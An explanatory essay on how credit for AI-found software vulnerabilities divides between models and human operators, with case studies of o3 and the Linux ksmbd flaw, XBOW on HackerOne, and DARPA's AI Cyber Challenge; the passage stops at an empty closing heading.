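# Apportioning credit between AI systems and human operators in vulnerability discovery

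## The steps behind a discovered vulnerability and who can do them

Vulnerability discovery is the search for flaws in software that someone could use to break its security. For decades people did this by reading code and running automated tools, then sorting through the results. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. They run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and code and can produce both. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, a review of the published evidence, that in 2024 such models mostly carried out single steps in pipelines that people had designed. By mid-2025 some systems could find and prove a flaw in a codebase without human intervention.

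An announcement that "AI found" a flaw usually leaves out some human work. Somebody picked the program, pointed to the risky part of it, wrote the instructions, or threw out the wrong answers. How much credit the AI system deserves depends on which of these jobs people did.

### From an idea to a report

NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US government's public database of known flaws, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. This means an attacker can read something private, change something they should not, or stop the system from working.

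A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) uses the word in this sense, while NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* applies it to an attack that uses such a flaw. Zero-days are especially strong evidence about AI. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a model cannot be repeating a flaw from its training data if nobody knew of the flaw. This rules out memory as the source of the answer, but the model may still have received a hint from the operator, the person or team that sets up and runs the system.

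Suppose a library, a reusable piece of software, opens photographs in an old file format. Each photograph can carry a caption, preceded by a number that gives its length in bytes. The programmer reserved 64 bytes of memory for the caption and wrote code that copies as many bytes as the file specifies, without checking that they fit. A 20-byte caption does no harm, but if the file specifies 500 bytes, the library writes 436 bytes past the end of the reserved space, over whatever else the program keeps there. The program may crash, and in bad cases whoever made the file gains some control over the program.

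To find this flaw, someone first has to choose the photo library as a target, which is sensible because many programs use it and it opens files from strangers. A person or a company usually makes this choice. Systems that pick their own targets are at the top of Lbath and colleagues' six-level autonomy scale.

Suppose the library has 400 source files. Most of them could not contain anything dangerous, so the next step is to choose which parts of the code to read. An experienced researcher would go straight to the code that handles outside input. A model can also narrow the search. Carlini and colleagues had theirs score every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to hold an interesting flaw, and began with the highest-scoring files. Often people and models share the work. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) first had AI agents list the places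 where a Windows driver accepts outside input. The researchers then suggested which places to examine and which types of flaw to look for.

The next step is what most people picture when they hear "discovery". A person or an AI system reads the caption code, notices that no line checks the length, and suspects a flaw. Such a suspicion is easy to form and may be wrong. Bajaj and colleagues report that most of the suspicions their agents raised about Windows drivers were false positives, meaning reported flaws that are not real. In the caption example, code in another file might check the length before it reaches this code.

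So the finder has to prove that the flaw is real, in this case by making a photograph whose stated caption length is too large, opening it, and checking that the library writes where it should not. Security researchers call this a proof of concept.

A proven flaw can still be trivial, and judging its importance takes knowledge of how people use the software. Bajaj and colleagues ran agents on about 25 web applications and got more than 200 reports, each with a proof of concept that the agents had already run. A further round of automated triage, which sorts findings by whether they are real and how much they matter, halved the number of reports. People reviewed the rest by hand and still found many false positives. Some attacks worked only in a test environment, and one could be triggered only by a developer who already had the organisation's credentials.

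Last, the finder reports the flaw to the maintainers, who do their own triage and write a fix. They customarily get a set period, commonly 90 days, before the details become public.

Real searches often loop back. After a failed proof, the finder returns to the code with a better idea of what to look for, and Bajaj and colleagues describe discarding or refining a suspicion as a normal part of the work. The order of the steps still matters for credit, because help with an early step makes every later step easier. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort cut one function out of the FreeBSD operating system and gave it to small models with a note that a certain length value came from the network packet. In the photo library, the equivalent would be handing over the twenty lines of caption code and mentioning that the length comes from the file. A model that spots the missing check has made a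 real contribution, but it did not have to search 400 files to find that code. Lbath and colleagues count a result as discovery only if nobody pointed the system to a candidate.

### What the model and the tools contribute

A language model can read the code and identify a possible flaw. It can also write the test photograph and explain why the flaw matters. On its own, though, it only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run the photo library.

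The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do. It can be just a request to find a vulnerability, or it can name the function and the type of flaw.

The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model code, tools and instructions, carries out the model's commands, feeds back the results, and handles the final output. Many sources call it a scaffold, but a few distinguish the two terms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, for example, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model. A model and its harness together make an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures the two working together. The success rate from such a test therefore doesn't show how much each contributed. Measuring that requires an experiment that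 changes one while holding the other fixed.

A fuzzer feeds a program masses of generated inputs and checks for crashes, without any understanding of the code. The common modern kind also records which lines of the program each input reaches. CNCF's *fuzzing handbook*, from a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, illustrates this with a toy parser that fails only if its input begins with "AB". Random guessing would take a while to produce both letters. But an input that happens to begin with A reaches a new line, so the fuzzer saves it and tries variations, and soon one of them has a B in second place. A fuzzer might well produce a long caption by the same process.

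Fuzzing is bad at finding flaws that appear only under an unusual combination of conditions. Bajaj and colleagues describe a reversed comparison in XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, which they call trivial to see for anyone looking at the right lines. A fuzzer would have had to vary several buffer sizes and the incoming network data at once to find it.

A crash checker confirms whether a memory error really happened, which can otherwise be hard to tell because a program can write past the end of its reserved space and keep running for some time. Trail of Bits' *Master fuzzing with our new Testing Handbook chapter* (2024) recommends the best-known one, AddressSanitizer, for use with fuzzers, and it works equally well with models. Carlini and colleagues used an earlier model to send 112 reports about the Firefox browser. All of them turned out to be real, which they attribute to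 the crash checker. That record reflects the checker at least as much as the model, because a model that is wrong nine times in ten will still produce accurate reports if the checker discards the wrong guesses. Crash checkers are no use for flaws such as a missing permission check, where the program runs normally but shows a user someone else's records. People or another model must filter those reports.

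"Harness" has a second meaning in fuzzing, where it is the small program that connects a fuzzer to a library. For the photo library, it might be ten lines that take bytes from the fuzzer and pass them to the caption code. CNCF puts the usual size at under 100 lines. When Bajaj and colleagues write that agents can generate harnesses for an entire codebase, they mean these connecting programs. A reader who took the word in its other sense would think the AI had built the software around it. Here, "harness" alone means the software around a model, and "fuzzing harness" means the connecting program.

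### Five questions to ask of any case

1. Who chose the target? A person who picks the photo library because it opens strangers' files has already judged that flaws there are likely and would matter.
2. Who narrowed the code? Going from 400 files to one function can be most of the search, or almost none of it if the target is small.
3. Who wrote the prompt, and what did it give away? "Find a vulnerability in this program" gives away very little, though it does suggest that there is one to find. "Is the caption length safe?" gives away nearly everything.
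4. Who built the harness? The builder decides whether the model can run the program, how many attempts it gets, and what happens to a suspicion once the model has raised it.
5. Who filtered the results? The answer may be a crash checker, a second model or a team of specialists. Choosing which of many runs to publish is filtering too.

The answers need not name a single party, and they do not all weigh the same. Two further distinctions help in weighing them.

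One distinction is between general setup and per-target setup. General setup is human work done once and reused on many targets. Building a harness is the standard example. SecurityBrief US quotes two Google Cloud authors on models that work within "an expert-defined harness", an arrangement that applies the experts' knowledge to every customer's code. The harness may improve the results a great deal, but it contains nothing about any particular flaw, and its owner can use it on the next program with little extra labour. Per-target setup is human work for one target, such as cutting out a function or hinting at what is wrong with it. Somebody has to repeat this work for each target, and it can contain part of the answer.

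Per-target work varies in how much information it gives the model. Compiling the photo library so that the model can run it is specific to that library, but gives the model no information about captions. Writing the fuzzing harness provides more information, because whoever writes it has to decide which function receives the fuzzer's data. Assigning credit requires separating the effort the work takes from the information it provides, so an hour spent compiling takes less away from the model's achievement than one well-aimed sentence in the prompt.

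The other distinction is timing. Choosing, narrowing, prompting and building mostly happen before a run. Help during a run is easy to overlook afterwards. Bajaj and colleagues let an agent ask for assistance while it examined the firmware of Bluetooth devices, and it asked them to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records radio traffic, and named suitable brands and models. An agent also spent two days failing to turn a Linux flaw the team had already found into a working attack, until a human expert supplied the missing step. In an unattended run, nobody intervenes between the start and the finished report, though people may have spent months preparing for it.

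Human help after a run is mostly checking the results. Lbath and colleagues do not let this checking lower a system's autonomy level, because it is how anyone measures whether the results are correct. That seems right for a system whose reports are nearly all sound, but much too generous for one whose operators must pick out five real flaws from a hundred reports. Their framework guards against this by crediting a system with a level only if most of its results are correct.

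### "Autonomous", "AI-assisted" and "found by"

Published accounts apply these words to different mixtures of human and machine work. In August 2025 Google announced twenty flaws found by Big Sleep, its AI system for vulnerability research. In a statement that Slashdot reprinted, Google wrote that each was "found and reproduced by the AI agent without human intervention" and also that it kept "a human expert in the loop before reporting". These statements can both be true, since the first describes the run and the second describes what came after it. The distinction is easy to lose in retelling. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* attributed to Google the view that AI could autonomously uncover and report vulnerabilities, although Google had put a person at the reporting step.

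A company can also describe the same discovery in two ways. Theori, the security company behind the discovery of the Linux flaw Copy Fail, answers the question of whether AI found it on the flaw's website with "AI-assisted", and credits the starting idea to a human researcher. In the summary of its press release, Theori (2026) describes the flaw as "Identified in just one hour" by its AI product, and it mentions the research team's expertise only further down.

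The word "assisted" also does not reliably mean that the model did less. Bajaj and colleagues use "LLM-assisted" (LLM means large language model) for work that found around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel. For the crash they describe at length, an agent selected the related functions and directed a fuzzer at them, the fuzzer produced the crash, and the agent then worked out the cause over several hours without manual effort.

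## OpenAI's o3 and a Linux file-sharing server, 2025

In the spring of 2025 Sean Heelan, a security researcher, was searching by hand for flaws in ksmbd, a file server inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Other machines reach ksmbd over the network, so a flaw there may let in an outside attacker. Heelan writes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he had taken up this work as a break from building tools on language models. When OpenAI released a new model, o3, he decided to test it on flaws he had already found, and during the test it reported one he had missed. That flaw is listed as CVE-2025-37899 in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

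Heelan published his prompts, his method of choosing code and his count of failed runs, so readers can separate much of his contribution from the model's.

### Testing o3 on a flaw Heelan had found

The test flaw, CVE-2025-37778, is a use-after-free, which means that a program keeps using a piece of memory after freeing it for reuse. The system may have put something else there, so the data may no longer be what the program expects. In ksmbd, one step of the login process freed a user's record while other code could still reach it. Heelan considered this a fair test because finding the flaw took some thought about which code ran when, but he could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes.

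Heelan could not give o3 all the code, because models accept a limited amount of text and do worse as the amount grows. He also wanted a selection that an automated tool could have made. A client sends ksmbd commands such as "session setup" or "log off", and a separate function, called a handler, deals with each one. Heelan gave o3 the session setup handler and the functions it calls, up to three calls deep. He added the code that receives requests and closes connections, to show how data reached the handler. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

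A program could apply the same rule to any server that works through commands. But Heelan chose the depth of three because it took in all the code needed to understand the flaw, and he knew that only because he had already found it. He also knew which handler to start from.

In the prompt, Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws and briefly explained how ksmbd works and what an attacker might do to it. In the standing instructions, which he put online with his other material, he asked the model to give a step-by-step path to any flaw, check every condition along the way, and report nothing rather than report a false flaw. He had not tested whether any of this wording helped, and he compared writing it to saying a prayer.

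He sent the same request 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and produced 28 false positives. A single run would most likely have reported no flaw. The three figures add up to 102, and Heelan does not explain the difference. He counts false positives by report and the other results by run, so perhaps a couple of runs contained more than one report.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan reads this as a two- to threefold improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to o3. The numbers are too small to firmly support that, because two equally good models would differ by this much about one time in five. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday* also suspected that Heelan had not let Claude think before it wrote its report.

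The gap between o3's eight finds and Sonnet 3.5's none is much harder to attribute to luck. It is also the best evidence in this case for the model's own contribution, because Heelan presents the results as coming from different models on the same test. Heelan's choice of code and his hint about the type of flaw were not enough for Sonnet 3.5 to find the vulnerability.

### Twelve thousand lines and a second flaw

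Heelan then gave o3 the handlers for all the commands at once. If o3 could still find the flaw, a future tool might be able to give a model entire files instead of carefully selected code. The handlers are in one file of about 9,000 lines. The code for connections and for passing commands to their handlers brought the total to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens.

In another 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw once. Newer models have had similar trouble with larger selections of code. In 2026, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reported weaker results on a full FreeBSD file than on the single function that contained the flaw.

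While reading the output of the other runs, Heelan came across a report about the log-off handler. A client can attach two connections to one session. If it logs off on one of them, ksmbd frees the user record, and a request on the other connection may still be using it. The report named the functions involved and gave the order of events. It also explained that the existing waiting step did not help because ksmbd waited only for requests on the connection that was logging off.

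This was the zero-day, CVE-2025-37899. Heelan had not known of it, although he had been auditing ksmbd and had used the two-connection feature in an earlier discovery. As far as he knew, nobody had publicly described a language model finding a flaw of this kind before.

Heelan also learned from the report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. It cleared the reference to the user record immediately after freeing the record. The log-off code already did that and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record between the two steps. Heelan went back to o3's reports on the first flaw and saw that some contained the same mistake and others avoided it. He says that with o3's help he would "in theory" have written a better fix, but he doubts that he would have read each report closely enough, among so many false ones, to notice the problem.

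Heelan does not state how many of the 100 runs reported the new flaw. Simon Willison, a programmer whose command-line tool Heelan used to send the requests, wrote in a blog entry that one run did, but Heelan gives that figure only for the known flaw. Heelan estimates a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50. One report of each flaw in 100 runs would fit this, but he does not show the calculation.

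On the smaller selection he had 8 true reports and 28 false ones. Cutting the code down had therefore made o3 more likely to find the flaw and left him far fewer false reports to read.

### "No scaffolding"

Heelan writes that he used nothing more complicated than the o3 API, which lets a program send text to the model and get text back, with "no scaffolding, no agentic frameworks, no tool use". This accurately describes the software. o3 could not open another file, search the code or run ksmbd, and the harness was a script that repeated a request and saved the answers.

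It poorly describes how much help o3 had. Heelan himself selected the code, supplied the background and checked the results, tasks that a more elaborate harness might have done.

He chose the target, a network-facing server he was already studying. He also narrowed the code, but this counts against the model less than it first appears to. In the first experiment he selected code to fit a flaw he knew. He did not know about the log-off flaw when he made the second selection, which included the log-off code only because it included every handler. Fort's small models had a single function to read, whereas o3 had to connect the log-off code with what a different connection might be doing at the same moment, somewhere in 12,000 lines.

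The prompt gave away more, because it named a class of flaw, use-after-free, that included the new one. Heelan had written it with the first flaw in mind, and he mentions no change to it for the second experiment. Both flaws also involved the same user record. A reader told to look for a use-after-free will naturally check each place where the program frees memory, and the log-off handler is one of those places. The published results don't show how much this hint helped, because Heelan did not report any runs without it.

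The simple harness was also his, and repeating the runs mattered. If Willison's figure is right, someone who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 90 percent chance of missing the zero-day.

Heelan also filtered the reports himself by reading them. He describes no crash checker or second model that sorted them for him. A Hacker News commenter, Retr0id, remarked that he was clearly "deeply familiar with this codebase" and so well placed to tell true reports from false ones. Another commenter pointed out that many AI users can't do this, and that open-source projects were already receiving a lot of worthless reports as a result. Someone with the same o3 output but no knowledge of ksmbd would have had a set of plausible reports that were nearly all wrong.

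A simple scoring program that checked each answer against the known flaw would not have caught the new flaw either, because it would have marked the log-off report as a false positive. It took a reader who understood the code to see that the report correctly described a different flaw.

### Who made the discovery

A reader whom Heelan addresses as Ryan raised this in the comments under the post. "Technically, you discovered" the flaw while reviewing the false positives from a test, he told Heelan. He also argued that language models understand nothing and cannot reason about code, and that a flaw closely related to the one in the test was no surprise. Ryan confused two experiments, since the 28 false positives he mentions came from the first and the new flaw turned up in the second. His point still holds, because nobody knew of the flaw until Heelan recognised the report as true.

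Heelan replied that he had given almost no thought to whether models really reason. He was happy to replace "comprehend" with "solve", a word he would also use of a fuzzer. He cared instead about whether he could build useful tools. He said that this requires a way to verify the results, and that once you have one, it doesn't matter if 99% of the output is nonsense. He finds it more helpful to think of a model as something like a fuzzer, where each run samples from a range of possible answers and most samples are worthless.

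This deals well with the complaint about the word "comprehend" but is less convincing on the question of credit, because a fuzzer's find comes with a crash that a machine can detect, while o3's find was an argument that a person had to judge. Heelan was describing a filter that he had not used here.

Such a filter was possible, at least for this type of flaw. The Hacker News commenter moyix proposed letting an agent send inputs to an unmodified ksmbd until KASAN, a Linux kernel error checker, detected a memory error. If Heelan had worked that way, Ryan's case would have been much weaker, because the proof would not have depended on Heelan's judgement.

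The fuzzer comparison also understates o3's contribution, because a fuzzer produces a crash and a person must then work out the cause. o3's report explained the flaw, including the point about two connections that Heelan had overlooked in his own fix. Heelan learned of the flaw from that explanation, so it is hard to call him its sole discoverer, even though he had to pick the explanation out of a hundred answers. o3 supplied the idea and the reasoning, while Heelan set up the search that produced them and recognised that they were right.

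In his post, Heelan writes both that he found the vulnerability and that o3 did. The press was less careful. The headline of The Cyber Express' *AI Finds What Humans Missed* credits o3 and leaves Heelan out, though its claim that humans missed the flaw is true at least of Heelan.

Eight months later, Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) discussed another zero-day, in a small JavaScript interpreter called QuickJS. He begins to say that he found it, then corrects himself: "more correctly: my Opus 4.5 vulnerability discovery agent found it". Opus 4.5 is an Anthropic model, and he was now running it as an agent, whereas he had sent o3 a single prompt. The post also argues that spending more on computing can replace human labour only if an agent can search, and a fast, accurate check can confirm the result, without human help. In May 2025, he had prepared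 the search and checked the result himself.

### Handing over the selection and the filtering

Later systems took over both jobs, though not always completely. In 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic searched the whole Linux kernel with a short script, which Michael Lynch describes in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. The script runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on each source file in turn, with a prompt to look there for a vulnerability. The prompt includes the file name as a "hint", but the script does this for every file, so the hint contains no human judgement about where the flaws are.

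Checking can be automated in a similar way. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a 2026 blog post, describes a chain of three agents. The first lists suspected vulnerabilities file by file, the second tests whether an input can reach the suspect code, and the third tries to make the program crash. The first step alone is close to what Heelan did with o3 and, according to the post, yields hundreds of mostly incomplete reports for an average project. The later steps discard most of these before a person sees them.

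Human review could still be the bottleneck. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), Carlini had identified five kernel vulnerabilities at the time of his talk, and someone still had to check hundreds of possible crashes.

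## XBOW and the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: unattended runs of systems that experts built

In 2025 two projects ran AI systems without human intervention from the start of a search to the finished report. XBOW, a commercial product, looked for flaws in companies' live websites. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, searched open-source code under rules that banned human help. In both projects, software did most of the work that Heelan had done himself when he chose code for o3 and read its answers. But specialists had spent a long time writing that software, and XBOW's staff checked its findings before sending them.

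### XBOW on HackerOne

In a bug bounty, an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays for valid reports. It publishes a scope, which lists the systems people may test and the kinds of flaw it wants reported. HackerOne hosts bounty programmes, along with disclosure programmes, which accept reports but usually pay nothing. It ranks participants by reputation points, which depend on the number and complexity of the flaws they report, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* In June 2025 the startup XBOW announced that its system, also called XBOW, had reached the top of the US ranking.

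XBOW is an automated penetration tester, meaning that it attacks a running system to find how an intruder could get in. The company tested it on open-source projects, where it could read the code, before using it on HackerOne, where it had to work from outside the system.

The platform lists hundreds of thousands of possible targets, far more than a startup could afford to test. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company narrowed them down. Language models and employees together converted the published scopes into machine-readable data. They made some mistakes, and one programme that did not allow automatic scanners expelled XBOW. A scoring system then ranked the sites by signals such as login forms, defensive software and the number of reachable pages. Other software grouped near-copies by comparing the sites' text and screenshots, so that XBOW did not repeat the same tests.

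Crash checkers are little help with web flaws, so XBOW's engineers wrote "validators", automatic checks for particular types of flaw. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an outsider's code run in another visitor's browser, the validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the code ran. Some validators used a language model, but Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor working on XBOW, attributed XBOW's success to the ones that did not. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him on the "good reasons not to trust language models" that report a vulnerability.

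The company's security team then reviewed the findings before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and when it announced its ranking it gave this breakdown:

| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (acknowledged, mostly without a fix) | 303 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
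| New | 33 |
| Awaiting review | 125 |

These figures add up to 1,044, slightly short of the stated total. They also contradict the announcement's statement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, because owners had not yet judged 158 of the reports and 245 had ended up as informative or not applicable.

Lbath and colleagues later wrote that programmes had judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports to be genuine. They cite XBOW's announcement, so the figure comes from the same data. The total of 886 leaves out new and waiting reports, and the 72% counts duplicates as genuine. Counting them is reasonable for measuring whether XBOW can recognise a flaw, but too generous for measuring discovery, because somebody had already reported those flaws. The share falls to 49% if duplicates count as failures and to 64% if they are left out.

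Some of the reports marked "informative" also described the flaw correctly. XBOW says many of the informative reports came from programmes that excluded flaws in third-party software or whole categories of flaw. Those reports broke the programmes' scope rules, which people had helped to convert for the system.

### How automated XBOW was

XBOW describes its system as requiring "no human input", but its founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that a person has to "decide what you point it at" by supplying a web address, and may add login credentials. The system then works alone. He also said that a task taking more than 100 attempts is a sign that engineers need to adjust the model. Even an unattended run can therefore reflect adjustments that engineers made after earlier runs.

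Some readers of the announcement objected that the process was not fully automated because people had filtered both XBOW's inputs and its outputs.

The objection is weaker when applied to the input, because a web address doesn't tell a system what is wrong with the site, and a password mainly lets it test pages that visitors see after logging in. The scoring system involved more human judgement, because the engineers had to decide which signals made a site worth attacking. They also concentrated on types of flaw that can be checked automatically. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such systems find are "relatively easy to test for, and easy to programmatically confirm". Concentrating on these flaws is a sensible way to design a product, but it means that XBOW's ranking is not evidence of equal skill at finding others. Michiel Prins, a co-founder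 of HackerOne, said that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in "business impact".

The objection about the output is harder to answer because XBOW has not published how many findings its staff rejected. De Moor put the false-positive rate at between 0 and 10 percent, depending on the type of flaw. If that rate applies to the findings before staff review, the reviewers would have rejected at most about 120 to leave 1,060, a much smaller contribution than rejecting hundreds. The review was also imperfect, since the team itself closed most of the 36 "not applicable" reports after submitting them.

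De Moor's figure is compatible with the much higher share that programmes turned down. A validator can confirm that code ran in a browser, but it cannot determine whether the site's owner cares. The staff could have judged this better, although the 209 informative reports suggest that they often misjudged it or did not try.

HackerOne's requirement that someone look at every report is a poor reason to reduce XBOW's credit, because it applies equally to a system that is always right and one that is usually wrong. GitHub requires everyone who submits to its bounty programme to validate their findings, whatever tools they use, and nobody would give a careful human researcher less credit for complying. XBOW's credit should depend instead on how many false reports its staff removed. If they removed many, the 72% measures XBOW and its staff together. Lbath and colleagues treat XBOW's result as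 the first discovery without human intervention, but note that staff reviewed the reports before submission. If they excluded this result, they would date the milestone two months later, to August 2025.

HackerOne also had trouble assigning credit, because its ranking compared XBOW with individual people. It promised separate leaderboards for individuals and companies in Prins's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, and soon introduced them. Prins told CyberScoop that many individual hackers use AI too, but that XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it. HackerOne thus classified XBOW by the organisation that ran it, not by whether a machine had found the flaws.

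### The rules and materials of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems" to find vulnerabilities in open-source software, prove them and write fixes. Seven of 42 teams advanced from the semifinal in August 2024, and each received $2 million from the agency (DARPA, 2024). The central rule was that a system could receive no human assistance while it was discovering and patching vulnerabilities, according to *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024) by Trail of Bits, a security company and one of the finalists.

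*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the final. Its authors include organisers of the contest and researchers at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind the winning team. The final lasted about 143 hours. Each system ran on an isolated network and managed its own computers, with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits to spend. It sent its answers straight to the scoring system, and no team member could look at them first. This is better evidence of an unattended run than XBOW's account, because an outside party set and enforced the conditions.

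The organisers, though, supplied much of what a researcher would normally have to prepare. They chose the software and took most of it from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, which provides fuzzing harnesses and instructions for compiling each project. The 24 projects in the scored challenges had 301 harnesses, which gave every system a ready-made list of places where outside input enters the code. The organisers did not score the five challenges that had no harnesses. Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and coping with unfamiliar build systems as steps towards "full autonomy" that a future contest could include.

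The organisers also narrowed the search in 32 of the 48 scored challenges by asking systems to examine a recent change to a project instead of the whole project. The changes that contained a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, whereas Heelan had given o3 about 12,000 lines. The systems still had to read the rest of the project to understand the change, but they knew where to begin. In some challenges the organisers also sent warnings that named a suspicious location. Eight of these 13 warnings were correct, and the systems had to work out which.

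### Planted and real flaws

The organisers wrote most of the flaws, modelling them on old ones, so that they could not have been in the language models' training data. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43. In the semifinal they had found 37 percent. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and then corrected the number to 63, so slides from the awards ceremony still show 77 percent.

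By DARPA's count, the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted in the contest software, six in C code and 12 in Java. The maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for the real flaws, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched, without explaining the difference. In 14 of the 15 Java cases on their list, the program ran out of memory or stack space, which usually crashes a program but doesn't let an attacker take it over. The C cases include memory errors in the widely used programs curl and Wireshark.

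Only the real flaws in these results could be credited to the systems as new zero-day discoveries. The planted flaws are more useful for measuring ability, because the organisers knew which ones the systems had missed.

People did not review these systems' findings, as they did XBOW's, and accuracy varied widely. Zhang and colleagues report that all 43 proofs counted for the winner, Team Atlanta, held up, compared with 62 percent of the 55 counted for Theori, the company later behind Copy Fail.

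Team Atlanta, which drew its members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, scored 392.8 points. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4 and Theori third with 210.7. These scores are a poor measure of skill at discovery, because patches earned more points than proofs and several systems broke down during the final. The records show no activity from the Trail of Bits system after the third of the final's seven phases, or from Theori's after the fourth. Another system, Lacrosse, produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. A person on duty might have restarted any of them. Part of Team Atlanta's lead was therefore due to its engineers' success in building software that kept running for six days.

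### Language models and fuzzers in the winning system

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, consisted of several systems running side by side. Team Atlanta describes three that looked for flaws, each with a different mix of techniques. The one for C relied mainly on a heavily modified fuzzer and used language models to write starting inputs and suggest variations. The second, which handled several programming languages, used models for more of the work, such as working out the input format a program expected. The third specialised in Java.

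The team distinguishes three levels of trust in a model. At the lowest, the model helps a conventional tool where it struggles. At the next, the model makes suggestions that may be wrong, but a bad suggestion only wastes time and cannot produce a false report. At the highest, an agent explores the code on its own and writes inputs intended to trigger a flaw. At every level, a finding counted only if the program crashed or a checker detected an error.

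According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's technical report, the system sent almost 700,000 queries to language models during the final. The queries cost $29,400 and computing cost $73,900. These figures show how much conventional processing surrounded the models, but they don't measure how much fuzzers contributed to discovery, because the computers also compiled projects and tested patches.

Nobody can reliably work out which component found a particular flaw. Zhang and colleagues explain that the teams uploaded incomplete logs and that their systems mixed several techniques, which makes crediting any one of them "inherently difficult". Instead, they ran a separate experiment using an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the fuzzing harnesses that could reach the planted flaws. It had 16 processor cores per harness, up to six hours and three attempts. This was easier than the contest,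 where systems had no information about which harnesses mattered.

The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where a working input often has to be a valid document or archive. The organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to fuzz because they wanted to test patching.

The competing systems found 54 flaws, including 22 that the fuzzer missed. A fuzzer could have found the other 32 without AI, although a model may have found some of them first. Zhang and colleagues mainly credit language models for the 22. Their best evidence is FuzzingBrain, which combined ordinary fuzzing with language models and almost nothing else, yet found several of the 22. The contest probably helped too by narrowing the search, since 15 of the 22 were in challenges that pointed to a recent change.

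### A controlled test of the Java component

Team Atlanta later ran a cleaner test of Gondar, a part of Atlantis that searches Java code. The team's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports results on 54 known flaws in 22 projects (the number of contest finds was also 54, by coincidence). Twenty of the flaws came from the contest, 19 were publicly recorded vulnerabilities, and the team planted the other 15.

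The team began with Jazzer, a standard fuzzer for Java. It triggered 8 of the flaws with 3 processor cores and 12 hours per target, and also 8 with 50 cores and 24 hours. In almost half of cases Jazzer never reached the dangerous code, and in another 39 percent it reached the code but didn't produce an input that triggered the flaw. Extra computing did not help because random changes rarely produce, for example, an archive with the right internal structure.

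Gondar starts from the operations that make such flaws dangerous, like a call that runs an operating-system command. A conventional code-analysis tool lists thousands of these operations, and automatic checks and a language-model agent reduce the list to a few hundred. A second agent reads the code leading to each one and writes inputs meant to reach it. A third tries to turn the inputs that succeed into proofs. Jazzer runs throughout, trying variations on everything the agents produce, including the inputs that fail.

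With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gondar triggered 41 of the 54. The team also removed agents one at a time. Without the agent that tries to reach dangerous code, Gondar reached 29 flaws instead of 42. Without the agent that turns inputs reaching that code into proofs, it triggered 18 instead of 37. Seven flaws were found only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together. For one of these, in the Apache ZooKeeper software, an agent analyzed the flaw correctly and built an archive that was nearly right, and Jazzer's variations on it then produced one that worked.

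This is strong evidence that language models did something in Java that fuzzing could not. The exact scores are less certain because Team Atlanta was testing its own system, and the models may have seen some of the 19 public vulnerabilities in training.

The choice of model also made a difference. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, triggered 27 flaws, more than three times Jazzer's total. The openly available GLM-5 triggered 35 for $392, roughly a seventh of what the leading models cost. But all the models worked within a strategy that people had devised, including the decision to start from dangerous operations, so these comparisons don't separate the models' contribution from the strategy's.

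### Expertise stored before the run

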